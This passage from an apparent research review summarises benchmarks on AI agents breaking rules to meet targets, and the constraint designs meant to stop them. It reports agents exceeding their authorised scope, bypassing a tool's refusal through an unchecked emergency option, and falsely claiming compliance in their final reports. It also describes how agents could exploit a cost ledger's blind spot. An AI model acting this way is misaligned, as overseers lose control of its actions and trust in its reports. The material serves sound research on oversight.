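Ordering the models to meet the target raised the average violation rate only modestly, from about 29 to 33 per cent. Each model faced each scenario with and without the order, and in 189 of these pairs it broke a rule at least once. It did so in both versions in 109 pairs, only when ordered in 50, and only when not ordered in 30. More careful wording of the target would therefore prevent only some of the violations.

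When the models later judged their own runs, seven of the 11 that had committed violations identified at least 82 per cent of those violations as unethical. This doesn't prove that they recognised the problem while acting, but it makes ignorance of the rules a less likely explanation.

The rates depend heavily on the scenario. Two scenarios involved almost the same statistical work, but models broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant application. The scenarios are artificial, nearly half concern healthcare, and no human checked the grades. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures, but at 95 per cent confidence it could still fail in up to 8.8 per cent of such scenarios. A newer model isn't necessarily safer, since the overall rate rose from 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.5.

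*ScopeBench* (2026) gives security-testing agents 30 tasks that they can complete only by going outside their authorised scope. When the instructions stated the scope, an automatic check found violations in 4.4 to 32.2 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Adding a judge that read the whole run raised the range to between 13.3 and 65.6 per cent, so the automatic check alone was a poor proxy for compliance.

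#### Rules that agents read and then break

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters where a rule appears. In its 97 office scenarios, an agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule, such as a requirement for a second signature, and nobody is available to grant an exception. In one version the user states the rule, and in another it appears only in an internal document that the agent has to consult. The agents ran with and without persistence, which means an instruction to finish the task and up to six automatic reminders.

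| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These figures are averages over 12 open models. With persistence, violations of the document's rule ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. The tests included no proprietary models.

In 98.3 per cent of the persistent agents' violations of a document's rule, the rule had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool. But the comparison between rules stated by a user and rules in a document changes more than the rule's position. A user who states the rule also names the items it covers, while an agent that reads the document has to work this out from what the tools show. A prominent position isn't always enough, since the written ban on collusion in the Cournot experiment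 was in the prompt and had no reliable effect.

Lee and colleagues had a language model examine 178 violations that occurred only with persistence. Most commonly, in 52 of them, the agent used an emergency option after the tool had refused the normal action. The tool required a reason but didn't check whether the conditions for an emergency were met, so mediation was incomplete. In 60 of the 178 runs, the agent falsely claimed in its final report that it had complied, so an enforcer that relies on agents' reports would have missed these violations.

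#### Teams under pressure

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both single agents and teams. The agents' instructions contained the rules, but a supposed superior pressed them to finish an urgent task. With GPT-4o, a single agent scored 72.1 per cent for compliance and completed 88.5 per cent of its tasks. A hierarchical team, in which a coordinator delegates work, scored only 38.5 per cent for compliance but completed 96.8 per cent of its tasks.

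Zhao and colleagues suggest that each member of the hierarchical team looked only at its own part, so nobody kept the whole rule in view, which would be the same failure as with separate checks. But the arrangements also differed in their prompts and roles, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Teamwork alone didn't cause the drop, since a team whose members debated their decisions scored 70.3. GPT-4o is an old model, but a hierarchical team using GPT-5 did no better, at 35.2.

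### Closing the gaps

One alternative to proxy constraints is to measure effects instead of counting actions. Mohammadi's ledger does this by charging for the loss that remains after refunds and cancellations. In simulation, it let through 1.7 times as much value as the best cap that applied the same charge to every type of purchase. The advantage shrank as the types became more alike.

The new measure can also be a proxy, because the ledger's charge ignores the worst 5 per cent of cases. Suppose an order has a 4 per cent chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its charge is zero, so the ledger would admit any number of such orders. Fifty of them would lose $200,000 on average. Agents looking for orders with low charges would favour such orders. A charge based on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, would be $80,000 per order. Mohammadi mentions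 expected shortfall but did not test it.

Incomplete mediation can be addressed by placing the check at the resource, where all the paths meet. Heng's command ledger worked this way with real agent teams, but the test covered only one tool. In *Unfinished-Bench*, a tool rejected an agent's attempt to sign as another person, but the agent completed the task through an emergency option. The tool could have allowed that option only when its own records showed that the conditions for using it were met. Lee and colleagues did not test this change, and it wouldn't work where deciding what counts as an emergency takes judgement.

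Anything that several agents use can weaken the isolation between them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every shared mechanism is a possible path for information between users, and advised minimising them. Agents that need common services can't be separated completely, so the designer has to check what each service lets one agent learn about another.

Mohammadi's rule of charging unrecognised actions at the highest matching rate resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. They argue that a mistaken permission is more likely to go unnoticed than a mistaken refusal. The mispricing runs in the procurement simulation support this reasoning, but none tested unrecognised actions. The rule also can't help when the enforcer mistakes an action for one charged at a low rate, or never sees the action.

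The remaining option is to train agents to respect a rule's purpose. Li and colleagues recommend training on cases where a rule conflicts with a target, so that agents treat rules as limits on their actions rather than considerations to weigh against success. They did not train any models to test this. Claude Opus 4.7's result shows that low violation rates are possible in these scenarios, but the benchmark can't show which part of the model's training was responsible.

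Training is most useful where no enforcer can directly measure whether agents are fulfilling a constraint's purpose, such as honest recording of results. For a hard constraint, training would have to make violations very rare. In Lee and colleagues' tests, persistent agents broke rules stated by the user in 8.5 per cent of runs. If ten agents each faced one such conflict and independently broke the rule at that rate, the chance of at least one violation would be 59 per cent.
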